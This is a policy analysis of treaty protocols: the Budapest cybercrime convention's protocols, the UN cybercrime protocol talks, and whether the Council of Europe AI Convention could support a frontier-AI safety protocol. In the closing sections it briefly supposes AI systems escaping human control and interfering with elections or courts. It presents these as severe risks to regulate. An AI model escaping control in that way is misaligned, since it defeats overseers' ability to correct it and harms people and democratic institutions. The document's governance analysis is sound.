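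The T-CY itself puts more effort into the Second Protocol. In June 2026 it encouraged parties to join the First, with no timetable, but asked them to ratify the Second "as soon as possible", according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026).

Governments may also be waiting for one another. A state gains little from the Second Protocol until the states that hold the data it needs have joined too. With five parties, only ten pairs of states can use the tools with each other, but if all 52 signatories ratified, 1,326 pairs could. A state that waits may therefore get dozens of partners instead of a few for much the same work of changing its laws.

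The incentive to wait is strongest with the United States. A state that mainly wants data from American companies has good reason to wait until the United States ratifies. The United States gains less from any single partner, so it may in turn want to see how many other states will join before it ratifies.

If this argument is right, ratifications will speed up once the Second Protocol is in force, and more so if the United States joins. The First Protocol is only a rough precedent. Five states ratified it in 2006, the year it entered into force, and no more than three have done so in any later year. If the Second Protocol follows the same pattern, reaching five ratifications will speed up the process a little, but most of its signatories will take many years to ratify.

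Serbia and Japan do not fit the argument well, since both ratified when there were almost no other parties to work with. They may have expected others to follow soon, or found that ratifying required little of them. Waiting for others to join could still explain why so few states have followed them, but no government is on record giving that as a reason.

### What are the EU and the Council of Europe doing?

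At its November 2025 plenary, the T-CY made the Second Protocol's entry into force a top priority for 2026 and 2027 and asked parties to "accelerate the process of ratification", according to the Council of Europe's *33rd T-CY Plenary adopts Workplan 2026–2027* (2025). It cannot set them a deadline, so its work is mostly persuasion and practical help.

Much of that help comes from the CyberSPEX project, which works mainly with EU member states. Its experts have written standard forms for requests and orders under Articles 6 to 9. T-CY members had until January 2026 to comment on the drafts, and the committee endorsed the forms in June. It described them as "non-binding, but acceptable", so a state can still use its own.

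The forms should make the protocol easier to use from the start. In the ticket-fraud case, the prosecutor could fill in a form that the provider's legal department already knew. Governments still need new laws, but with the forms they do not each have to design a procedure from scratch.

Companies also need to know that an order is genuine, since a criminal could pose as a foreign police officer to get a customer's address. In June 2026 the T-CY's secretariat proposed a project on verifying orders, requests and exchanges of data. The T-CY noted the idea and invited contributions, which suggests that this part of the system is at an early stage.

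CyberSPEX also trains the people who will use the protocol. In May 2026 it held a workshop in Bucharest on using the Convention's 24-hour network for the new tools. In September it worked in The Hague on the admissibility of electronic evidence and presented a model training course to a network of European cybercrime prosecutors and judges. The course in Milan drew judges and prosecutors from seven Italian districts, who cannot use the new tools yet because Italy signed the protocol on the opening day but has not ratified it.

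Hungary's ratification is the one possible success for CyberSPEX. The Council of Europe announced it under the project's name in *CyberSPEX* (2026), which also describes the project's general support for countries preparing to ratify. This does not show that Hungary would have ratified later, or not at all, without the project. The training for Hungarian prosecutors took place seven months after ratification.

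The other ratifications do not help to isolate CyberSPEX's effect. Costa Rica ratified ten weeks after Hungary, but it, Serbia and Japan are all outside the group of states that CyberSPEX mainly serves. Of the 22 EU members that have signed, 21 have yet to ratify, though some may be close. The project may shorten their preparations considerably, but one ratification is too few to tell.

There is a stronger case that the Council of Europe's wider programme increased signatures. The Council credits its Cybercrime Programme Office in Romania with helping with the signature process, which is believable because signatures cluster around ceremonies. However, the Council is assessing its own work, and many states might have signed anyway.

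Lack of money may limit what the Council can do next. Many parties to the Convention are not members of the Council and so do not pay into its ordinary budget, which covers only part of the T-CY's costs. The rest comes from voluntary contributions, largely through the Octopus Project. In June 2026 the T-CY warned that the project's existing funding would run out by January 2027, and that it would have to consider other ways of working without more money.

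## When do protocols widen a treaty, and when do they divide its members?

Most of the Budapest Convention's 84 parties have joined neither protocol. Thirty-eight have joined the First Protocol, and four have ratified the Second. Whether this is a failure depends on what governments would have done without the protocols and how many members a protocol needs to be useful.

### What negotiators gain by moving a dispute into a protocol

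A dispute over one offence can delay a whole treaty. The objectors may stay out if the treaty includes the offence, but leaving it out means that no member has a treaty duty to punish the act. With a protocol, both groups can join the main treaty, and the majority can accept the additional duty among themselves.

Under the First Protocol, 38 states accepted duties on racist speech that the Convention does not contain. The United States refused the protocol but ratified the Convention, so other parties can ask it for evidence from American companies. If the drafters had put the racist speech offence in the Convention itself, the United States might have refused the entire treaty.

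The drafters could instead have put racist speech in the Convention and allowed reservations, so that the United States could join and opt out of that part. The main difference is that a state joining a treaty accepts all of it unless it makes a reservation, whereas a state that ignores a protocol stays outside it. Austria and Belgium signed the First Protocol in 2003 and have never ratified it. They would probably be bound by the same duties today if the offences were in the Convention. A protocol makes it easy for objectors to stay out, but it also leaves out states that had no strong objection.

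A protocol can also start sooner than an amendment, because it does not have to wait for every party.

### What they give up

Each protocol creates another tier of obligations, so before asking for help, a prosecutor has to check which treaties the other state has joined and with what reservations. Two protocols can also have too few parties in common to work together. Serbia is the only state that has ratified both the First and Second Protocols. Unless another party to the First provides the fifth ratification, which will bring the Second into force, no two states will have to use the Second's tools for racist offences when it takes effect.

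A more serious problem is that the states with the most to change often have the most reason to stay out. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States, then the largest emitter, signed it but never ratified it. To prevent the protocol from taking effect with only minor emitters, its drafters had required ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries that together produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, the protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified it in late 2004. The Budapest protocols need only five ratifications, from any states that join. They can take effect sooner, but the states that hold most of the evidence or host most of the racist material may not take part.

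Governments can also use a future protocol to avoid a decision. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that regulates particular weapons through protocols, held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the conference failed to open negotiations on AI weapons after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. One government could block negotiations because the conference works by consensus, whereas a single party cannot veto a draft protocol in the T-CY.

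### How a framework convention is supposed to work

Some treaties, known as framework conventions, leave much of their content to protocols from the start. Villalobos and Maas examine them in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* to judge whether a worldwide framework convention on AI, separate from the Council of Europe's, would work. They describe a process in which states first agree on a treaty with broad duties, then negotiate protocols that make those duties specific. The first treaty normally states the objectives, commits the parties in general terms to take measures or develop policies, and creates a conference of the parties and a secretariat to keep the process going. Usually only parties to the first treaty can join the protocols.

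States accept vague duties more easily, so rival groups may join the same treaty instead of writing competing ones. The parties can then add detail as they learn more. This matters for a new technology because treaties are hard to amend, and a detailed text could lock in an early mistake for decades. The general duties are usually minimums, and a government may set stricter ones in its own law.

Villalobos and Maas also warn that governments may treat the minimum as all they need to do. States often choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, and the same deadlock may recur when they negotiate the protocols. Some states may ratify the vague parent convention but refuse the protocols that would give it force. The result could be an "illusion of comprehensive international regulation" that draws attention away from better solutions.

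Their evidence on delay comes from environmental treaties:

| Parent convention | Later treaty | Time between the two entering into force |
|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| UN climate convention | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Cartagena Protocol, on genetically modified organisms | 10 years |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Nagoya Protocol, on sharing benefits from genetic resources | 21 years |
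| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |

These gaps include both the time governments took to agree on a text and the time they took to bring it into force. Governments adopted Kyoto almost four years after the climate convention entered into force, then took more than seven years to bring it into force, so most of that delay came from ratification. The Paris Agreement entered into force less than a year after its adoption, so almost all of its 22-year gap passed before governments had agreed on the text. Whatever the cause of the delay, a framework convention can leave its parties with only general duties for a decade or more.

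States concluded the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, much faster, less than three years after its parent treaty. It also had features the others lacked: a few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and the protocol required parties to stop trading in the chemicals with states outside it. One success is not enough to show which of these mattered most.

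### Conditions for a framework that gets filled in

Villalobos and Maas want a hybrid, with specific duties wherever states already agree and general ones elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is such a hybrid, with detailed rules on moving waste between countries, but it left the question of who pays for damage to a later protocol. The risk is that a question deferred in this way can remain unsettled. Governments adopted the liability protocol in 1999, and 25 years later it was still not in force.

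They also argue that compliance checks should begin at once instead of waiting for a protocol. If states will not accept a full system, the convention could create a basic one for the conference of the parties to develop.

To prevent drift, the parent convention could list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. Such a duty can make governments negotiate, but it cannot make them agree or ratify. The Second Protocol, for example, is short of ratifications even though governments finished the text in 2021.

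Finally, Villalobos and Maas suggest that the convention could reward members by tying access to markets, or to some of the technology's benefits, to compliance. The nuclear non-proliferation regime similarly offers help with civilian nuclear energy to states that give up nuclear weapons. Tying access to compliance is probably the most powerful of their conditions, since it alone changes what a state loses by staying out. It is also hard to negotiate, because the states that control the markets or the technology must be willing to withhold them. Villalobos and Maas accept that even a well-designed convention could fail.

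### Why the Budapest Convention could survive weak protocols

The Budapest Convention was complete enough to work on its own. It defines even basic terms such as "computer system" and "computer data", which a Council of Europe table reproduces in comparing it with the UN's cybercrime treaty. Its parties therefore knew what they had agreed to do without needing a protocol. If the Second Protocol never entered into force, investigators would have to keep using the existing procedure, which is slower than the one the protocol offers.

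The more a parent convention leaves to its protocols, the more it matters which states join them. Under a framework convention, a state that accepts only the parent convention may be required to do little more than take appropriate measures. If only 5% of the parties then ratified a protocol, as with the Second Protocol so far, almost all the specific duties would fall on that 5%.

### A protocol to the UN's cybercrime convention

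Negotiators of the UN's 2024 cybercrime convention used the promise of a protocol to end a dispute. Russia, which started the process that led to the convention, wanted it to cover much more. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* contrasts Russia's requests, which included "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", with a treaty that covers hacking and fraud.

At the final negotiating session for the UN cybercrime convention in August 2024, the Russian Federation (2024) said it still wanted a broad list of offences, including extremism, terrorism, and trafficking in drugs and weapons, and would accept only a protocol as an alternative. It added that Western delegations had said earlier in the talks that such offences could go into a protocol. This is Russia's account, but it fits the outcome. The United Nations' *Draft resolution for consideration by the General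 Assembly* (2024), which accompanied the convention, directed the negotiating committee to continue its work and draft a protocol on "additional criminal offences as appropriate". It scheduled two ten-day sessions, the first in Vienna two years after the convention's adoption and the second in New York the following year.

The proposals for that protocol are broad. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that Russia's draft covers terrorism, extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content, incitement to suicide and criminal uses of AI. A catch-all clause would preserve the criminalisation of other intentional unlawful acts that are committed through computer systems and cause substantial harm. China wants to outlaw deliberately spreading false information using AI. It also proposes possible liability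 for companies that should have known criminals were using their advertising, technical support or payment services.

Russia's plans may also have grown. A document on the website of the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh said the protocol was expected to contain only additional offences, but the proposals that Anjum and Abdalla describe would add electronic surveillance and undercover operations online.

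Other governments are more cautious:

- The United States considers the talks premature, since the convention is not in force and nobody has tested it. It wants states to decide whether they need a protocol before they discuss its contents, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.
- Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador broadly support a protocol but want to limit it. Brazil has warned against offences that lack enough international agreement.
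- The European Union wants evidence of a gap first, and then only narrow offences specific to computers.
- The United Kingdom would ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other treaties leave a real gap.
- Norway opposes new offences where using a computer does not materially change the nature, scale or effect of the crime.

Many of the offences Russia lists would fail the British and Norwegian tests. Drug trafficking is already a crime under other UN treaties. According to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*, negotiators dealt with this in Article 4, which requires parties to ensure that offences under the other UN treaties they have joined are also crimes when committed through computer systems. According to the United Nations resolution, the convention will also help states share electronic evidence of terrorism and trafficking in drugs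 and firearms. Russia has a stronger case that no worldwide treaty covers "extremism", but governments disagree about what that word means.

Critics fear that the protocol will bring back the offences that negotiators kept out of the convention. Propp calls the January meeting another chance for Russia to advance its "information control agenda". An article in Just Security traces this agenda to official Russian doctrines, including one from 2016 whose goal was full state control over information in the country.

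Under the UN convention, in the text published by the Council of the EU, a protocol does not bind a state that stays out of it, but people living in a state that joins cannot opt out. If several states agreed to treat criticism of the authorities as extremism, they could use a protocol to help one another investigate critics. The protocol might also make such laws look more legitimate elsewhere. The First Protocol to the Budapest Convention raised a milder version of this problem, which its drafters tried to limit through narrow definitions, reservations and the European human rights convention. The human rights convention no longer binds Russia, which has left the Council of Europe.

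Under the UN treaty, however, the conference of the parties cannot consider adopting a protocol until the convention has at least 60 parties. Only three states have ratified it. Once the conference can consider a protocol, it must seek consensus and can vote only as a last resort. Adoption then requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. States that have not ratified will have no vote, so those that want a narrow protocol have a reason to ratify the convention, even if they never intend to join the protocol.

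It is unclear how much states will negotiate in January. In early 2026, they failed to agree on how far civil society and companies could take part in the conference. Ian Tennant, of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, wrote afterwards that discussions of a protocol would have to wait until states had settled those rules. But a foreign ministry official said in November that the protocol negotiations would begin in Vienna in January, according to *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ.

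The scheduled sessions resemble the deadlines that Villalobos and Maas recommend, and they have kept the subject under discussion. But they have also made governments propose additions to the convention before anyone knows how it works in practice. A deadline that ran from the convention's entry into force, or from a first review of its use, would avoid this.

### A protocol on criminal assets

The Council of Europe opened another protocol for signature in 2026, on the first day of its annual Octopus conference on cybercrime. The protocol adds to the 2005 Warsaw Convention on money laundering, the confiscation of criminal proceeds and the financing of terrorism. The Council of Europe (2026) says it strengthens authorities' ability to confiscate criminal assets, including crypto-assets.

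The 21-year gap between the parent convention and the protocol is about the same as that between the Budapest Convention and its Second Protocol. In both cases, states returned to a working treaty after technology had changed the problem. Crypto-assets, for example, barely existed as an idea when the parent convention was concluded in 2005.

The European Union and eight states signed on the first day: the United Kingdom, Luxembourg, Monaco, San Marino, Greece, Hungary, Georgia and Montenegro. This is a modest start compared with the Second Protocol, which twenty-two states signed on its first day. But signatures predicted little about how fast the Second Protocol would gain ratifications, and the number of signatories may matter less here than which states they are. The United Kingdom, Luxembourg and Monaco are financial centres, and criminals keep money where they expect it to be safe, so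 ratification by these three would probably help investigators more than ratification by many states where criminals hold few assets.

### Three questions to ask before choosing a protocol

These cases suggest three questions that governments could answer before drafting a protocol. Would two states benefit from it if no others joined? Could states outside the protocol undo what its parties achieve? And does a state lose anything by staying out?

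| Protocol | Would two parties benefit alone? | Could outsiders undercut it? | What does a state lose by staying out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | Very little, unless both were large producers | Yes, but the trade ban shrinks their market | Trade in the chemicals with parties |
| Budapest, First | Somewhat, by helping each other prosecute | Yes, because websites can move to their territory | Easier help with racist offences |
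| Budapest, Second | Yes, through faster access to each other's data | Partly, because offenders can use providers there | Faster access to parties' data |
| Criminal assets | Yes, if suspects in one keep assets in the other | Partly, because criminals can move assets there | Probably, better help with confiscation |
| UN, on Russia's draft | Somewhat, by helping each other prosecute | Yes, for online content | Easier help with the added offences |

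A protocol widens a treaty most reliably when any two parties can use it and outsiders cannot easily undermine it. The Second Protocol nearly meets these conditions. If a state stays out, its investigators cannot use the new tools and other states cannot use them with its companies, but the tools still work between the parties.

The First Protocol does worse on the second question. Germany and Portugal can help each other prosecute someone for a post, but neither can make the United States remove it. The protocol can still achieve its narrower purpose of bringing its parties' criminal laws closer.

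If states outside a protocol can undermine it, the protocol needs either the most important states as members or a penalty for staying out, as in the Montreal Protocol. Otherwise its parties take on obligations while the regulated activity moves elsewhere. The Kyoto Protocol had this weakness because factories could move to countries without emissions limits.

The answers do not predict how quickly states will join. The Second Protocol does better than the First on all three questions, yet far fewer states have ratified it. If its benefits matter as much as the table implies, the states that send the most requests for foreign data should be among the next to ratify once its tools work. If those states do not ratify soon after that, the burden of changing national law probably matters more than the protocol's benefits.

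## Does the Council of Europe AI convention leave room for a protocol on frontier AI?

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI (the AI Convention) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It has no article on additional protocols, but several passages leave room for one on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A protocol could cover most of what the AI Convention leaves out, with the main exception of national defence.

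### What the AI Convention requires

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the convention's text. The convention's purpose is to keep activities in an AI system's life, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition includes frontier models, but no article deals specifically with them.

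Each party must put seven principles into effect: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. It must also provide remedies for rights violations that result from AI, adopt measures to assess and reduce risks, and have an independent body oversee compliance. It must report to the other parties on what it has done within two years of joining.

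These duties are general. For example, a party must ensure "adequate" transparency, but the AI Convention does not list what a developer has to disclose. The Council of Europe (2024) accepts in the explanatory report that a government may comply by keeping its existing laws.

The Council of Europe chose a framework convention deliberately. According to Stoyanova (2025), *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a preparatory study in 2020 compared this form with an ordinary, more detailed convention. The study gave three reasons for the looser form: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The first reason implies that detailed duties could be added later.

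### Four limits

**Private companies.** A party must apply the AI Convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies, but it can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The Council of Europe explains that the other measures may be voluntary, so a government need not pass a law. This matters for frontier AI because private companies develop most of it.

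Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates companies directly. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly wanted all member states to apply the treaty fully to companies, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

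A party does not have to apply the AI Convention to activities that protect its national security interests. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.

The AI Convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer makes a system available, its design and development should in principle comply with the treaty too. The treaty can therefore cover decisions a company made during training, but usually only after the system is released.

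**National defence.** Defence is outside the scope altogether.

The AI Convention allows only one reservation, for federal states whose central government cannot bind their regions. A party therefore cannot use reservations to add its own exclusions.

### How the United States and the European Commission shaped these terms

The Council keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential, as Stoyanova confirmed with the drafting committee's secretariat in April 2025. The published drafts show what changed and when. The best account of why is Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, but it relies heavily on anonymous interviews, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

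The early drafts, from June 2022 and early 2023, covered AI activities by "public or private actors". They also gave people specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct regulation of companies and most of these rights, and the final text did not restore them.

According to Hoxtell, the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The Commission was still working on the AI Act and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. It slowed the negotiations until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022, and serious bargaining began only in spring 2023.

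The Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default but let each party exempt them. The United States wanted companies left out unless a party chose to include them. Congress had not agreed on a law for AI companies, and the Biden administration's own powers extended mainly to federal agencies. American negotiators said they could not sign on any other terms, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported them.

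The Commission could give way because companies in the EU would have to obey the AI Act whatever the treaty said. It also preferred a flexible treaty with many members to a strict one with few. In return, it secured a requirement that each party declare how it will deal with companies. Hoxtell concludes that the American model prevailed. The final text is slightly stronger than that model, since no party may ignore companies, but the difference is small if voluntary measures are enough.

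The two sides swapped roles on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it because any government might eventually apply to join, and they did not want states with poor human rights records to use security as an excuse. The Commission had no mandate to agree. EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they wanted it kept out of the treaty too. The United States eventually accepted the exemption. Hoxtell credits civil-society groups with the wording that security activities must respect international law.

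Research caused less argument. Civil-society groups wanted duties to begin at the earliest stage of development, but governments feared that this would hold back innovation and argued that the risks to rights arise when people use AI.

The terms on companies and national security thus depended much on what American and EU law allowed at the time. They don't show that governments thought AI was safe in these areas, and a government whose law has since changed might accept stricter terms in a protocol. The research exemption may be harder to revisit, because governments on both sides of the Atlantic supported it.

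### Is the AI Convention in force?

The AI Convention is not yet in force, although some web pages describe it as such. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. So far it has one, from the EU, which ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed the EU and 20 states as signatories in October 2026. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

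The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council members, because the EU is not a member. None of its 27 member states has signed separately. The AI Convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from the 15 Council members that have signed or from others that sign later. If all four came in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

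The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which drafted the treaty, finished its mandate at the end of 2025. The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) replaced it on 1 January 2026 and held its first plenary that April. CDNET promotes signatures and ratifications, and acts as the treaty's custodian until the parties have their own body.

### Where the text allows additions

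The clearest opening for a protocol is in the preamble, where the negotiators recognised the treaty's "framework character" and wrote that it "may be supplemented by further instruments to address specific issues". A preamble does not oblige the parties to negotiate anything, but it helps show what they intended. This wording would count against any objection that a protocol was foreign to the treaty's design.

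Article 23 of the AI Convention creates a Conference of the Parties, whose tasks include considering "the possible supplementation to or amendment of this Convention". The Budapest Convention uses almost the same words, and the T-CY relied on them as its basis for drafting the Second Protocol. The Conference could also claim the role of drafting a protocol, but it will not exist until the AI Convention enters into force.

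Article 22 leaves parties free to give people more protection than the AI Convention requires. The Council of Europe explains that this covers "future binding international instruments" as well as national law. A protocol would fit easily within this article if it added safeguards, but not if it weakened existing ones.

The drafting committee's mandate also allowed for more than one treaty. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) state that the legal framework could include "additional binding or non-binding instruments" on the use of AI "in specific sectors". For example, the plan at the preparatory stage was to leave manipulated content such as deepfakes to other sectoral instruments, according to an EU memorandum on EU Monitor.

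This supports a frontier-safety protocol less than it may seem to. The same frontier model may serve both health care and policing, so frontier AI is not a sector in the way they are. The committee's mandate has expired, and its list of tasks for 2024 and 2025 included no protocol. The preamble's phrase "specific issues" is broader and is in the treaty itself.

Article 28, on amendments, is the least useful route. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, as under the Budapest Convention. The explanatory report describes this procedure as mainly for minor changes and suggests "amending protocols" for major ones. An amending protocol is different from an additional protocol, and governments that confuse the two could think a frontier-safety protocol needs unanimous ratification.

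The Council of Europe's *Modèle de clauses finales pour les conventions, protocoles additionnels et protocoles d'amendement* (2017), a set of standard closing articles for its treaties, distinguishes amending protocols from additional protocols. An amending protocol changes the parent convention's articles and generally needs ratification by every party. An additional protocol supplements the parent convention and needs only a set number of ratifications. A protocol's type depends on its content, whatever title the negotiators give it.

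If some governments wanted rules for models still in development, they could propose a protocol deleting the research exemption from Article 3. That would amend the AI Convention, so a single party could block it. They could instead leave Article 3 alone and propose a protocol that creates separate duties for its own parties, which could start with a few willing states.

### What procedure would apply?

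Since no article of the AI Convention deals with protocols, the Council of Europe would rely on its ordinary treaty-making practice. As it did for the AI Convention, the Committee of Ministers would probably instruct a committee to negotiate the text, then adopt it and open it for signature. This process does not require the AI Convention to be in force. The First Protocol to the Budapest Convention, for example, opened for signature before that convention took effect.

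CDNET could start the process now, because it may propose new standards to the Committee of Ministers. But a protocol is not among the eleven tasks in the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), which run to the end of 2027. Most of the tasks concern HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CDNET must also complete a study of trends in AI use by June 2027 and a report on the Council's strategy for emerging technologies by the end of that year. Either could lead to a proposal for a protocol, and the Committee of Ministers could also ask for one sooner.

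Each of the Council's 46 member states has a vote in CDNET. The EU, the United States, Canada and Japan may attend but not vote, although a non-member state that had ratified the AI Convention could vote when the committee dealt with that treaty. The lack of a vote may not matter much. The United States had none in the drafting committee, but it still got most of what it wanted on companies because other governments wanted its signature.

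After the AI Convention enters into force, the Conference of the Parties could take over the preparatory work. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months. Those rules will determine whether one party can hold up a draft protocol, which no single party can do in the T-CY. The Conference should have steadier funding than the T-CY, because the AI Convention obliges parties from outside the Council to contribute to its costs.

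For the final clauses, the negotiators could adapt the Council's 2017 model, which is not binding. Under the model:

- Any signatory of the parent convention may sign the protocol, which in this case would include the EU and the United States.
- A signatory may ratify the protocol only if it has already ratified the parent or does so at the same time.
- The protocol enters into force about three months after five ratifications, including three from Council members, though the negotiators may change these numbers.
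- A state that leaves the parent convention automatically leaves the protocol.

These thresholds match the AI Convention's, so any five ratifications that were enough for the protocol would also be enough for the Convention. The protocol could not take effect without it. Work on a protocol could also give a government that cares mainly about frontier AI a reason to ratify the Convention.

Drafting a protocol on frontier AI might take less time than the four years spent on the Second Protocol. The CAI finished the AI Convention in about two years, from its first meeting in April 2022 to March 2024. But that convention sets out general principles, and negotiators would probably take longer to agree on precise duties for companies.

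### Could a protocol cover what the AI Convention excludes?

An additional protocol can set its own scope, as the First Protocol to the Budapest Convention did by covering racist speech. But the limits in Article 3 of the AI Convention differ in wording, and one of them comes from outside the treaty.

| Area | Rule in the AI Convention | Could a protocol go further? |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Each party must address the risks but chooses how | Yes, by requiring specific measures |
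| National security | A party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty | Yes, if its parties agree |
| Research and development | The treaty "shall not apply" to most work on unreleased systems | Yes, if the protocol defines its own scope |
| National defence | Outside the scope | Probably not within the Council of Europe |

The rule on companies is the easiest to build on, because the AI Convention already obliges every party to address the risks that companies create. Each party now chooses its own measures, and a protocol would only replace that choice with agreed measures. The national security rule is no legal obstacle either, because it exempts governments from a duty without forbidding them to accept one.

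To cover research, the protocol would have to state clearly that it applies to systems before release. If it only extended the AI Convention's existing duties to frontier models, a government could argue that the convention's research exemption still applied.

A clear scope would also settle whether a powerful model counts as "made available for use" when a company has finished it and its own engineers use it every day, but the public cannot. The AI Convention does not define the phrase, so one government could treat the model as available and another could treat it as exempt research. The exemption would not apply in either case if the company tested the model in a way that could interfere with people's rights, for example by letting it attack real computer networks.

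The limit on defence is different because it comes from the Council's founding treaty, the Statute. Article 1 puts matters of national defence outside the organisation's scope, and the AI Convention repeats this wording. Governments that wanted binding rules on military AI would need to negotiate them elsewhere.

The line between civilian and military uses is hard to draw, since a company may sell the same model to the public and to an army. The Council of Europe addresses a similar problem in the national security exemption by keeping a "dual use" system within the AI Convention insofar as its intended uses are unrelated to national security. A protocol that took the same approach to defence could cover the training and public release of a general-purpose model, but probably not a version built for the armed forces.

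### Do severe risks fit the treaty's purpose?

Severe risks from frontier AI include helping someone make a biological weapon, disabling essential services through cyberattacks, and escaping human control. The AI Convention mentions none of these. Its drafters said its purpose was limited to matters within the Council's mandate, and they did not intend it to regulate "artificial intelligence technologies as such".

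The case for including such risks rests on their consequences. An attack that kills thousands of people violates the right to life, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects. A system that escaped control and interfered with elections or courts would directly threaten democracy and the rule of law. Stoyanova argues that the AI Convention places positive obligations on states to regulate private actors, including by preventing harm.

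The drafters also knew about the debate over frontier AI. The explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired the negotiations. Governments issued that declaration at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, where they discussed possible catastrophic harm from frontier models.

The preamble is less helpful. It encourages governments to consider "wider risks and impacts", including those to human health and the environment. A supporter of a protocol could cite this as an invitation to write one, but an opponent could reply that the negotiators placed these risks outside the treaty's main subject by calling them "wider".

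On balance, severe risks fit the AI Convention's purpose if the protocol ties its duties to harm to people or to democratic institutions. The protocol might use a model's capabilities or the computing power behind it to decide which developers have duties, as long as these serve as signs of such harm. Rules aimed mainly at market concentration or job losses would fit less well, since the Convention does not expressly regulate the economic side of AI.

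Several existing articles would give a protocol something to build on:

| Provision | What a party must do now | Weakness for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (Article 12) | Promote reliable systems "as appropriate", possibly with quality and security requirements | Sets no minimum standard |
| Safe innovation (Article 13) | It is "called upon" to enable supervised testing environments | No developer has to use them |
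| Risk management (Article 16) | Have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks | Relies partly on a system's intended use |
| Bans (Article 16, paragraph 4) | Assess whether certain uses need a moratorium, a ban or other measures | Covers uses, and each party decides alone |
| Information (Article 25) | Exchange useful information "as appropriate", including on risks found in research | Sets no deadline or required content |

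Article 16, the strongest of these provisions, requires that measures reflect both the severity and the probability of harm, so a party can justify strict precautions against an unlikely disaster. It also calls, "where appropriate", for testing before first use and after significant changes. The explanatory report suggests that this testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system.

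Article 16 is harder to apply to a general-purpose model because it requires parties to consider a system's context and intended use. An assessor can examine the intended use of a hospital's diagnostic tool, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, and its developer may not have intended the most dangerous one. A protocol would need to require assessment of a model's capabilities as well as its intended uses.

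The explanatory report comes closest to the problem of control in its comments on Article 15, which deals with safeguards for people whom AI significantly affects. It recommends that, where appropriate, a system under human oversight have "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and respond to its human operator. This passage is about systems that make or inform decisions affecting people's rights, such as whether to grant a welfare claim. The same idea would suit a frontier model acting on its own, but the report only recommends it and does not bind the parties.

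Under the provision on bans, a government that considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights must assess whether to prohibit it, but may decide not to. The provision also does not address whether a company may train or keep a dangerous model that nobody has yet used. A protocol could cover that earlier stage if its parties were willing to regulate development as well as use.

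## What could a frontier-safety protocol contain, and who would accept it?

No government or Council of Europe body appears to have formally proposed a protocol on frontier AI. CDNET, the Council of Europe committee responsible for the AI Convention, is the obvious place to raise one. It first met in April 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), members were particularly interested in quantum technologies, neurotechnology, AI companions, robotics and online hate speech, and they set up working groups on trends in AI use, procurement and interoperability. The report mentions neither a protocol nor catastrophic risk. CDNET planned to meet again on 21–23 October, so someone may have raised the idea since.

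The task in CDNET's mandate closest to frontier AI is representing the Council of Europe in other organisations' work. The Council's examples include the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the G7's reporting framework for developers of advanced AI.

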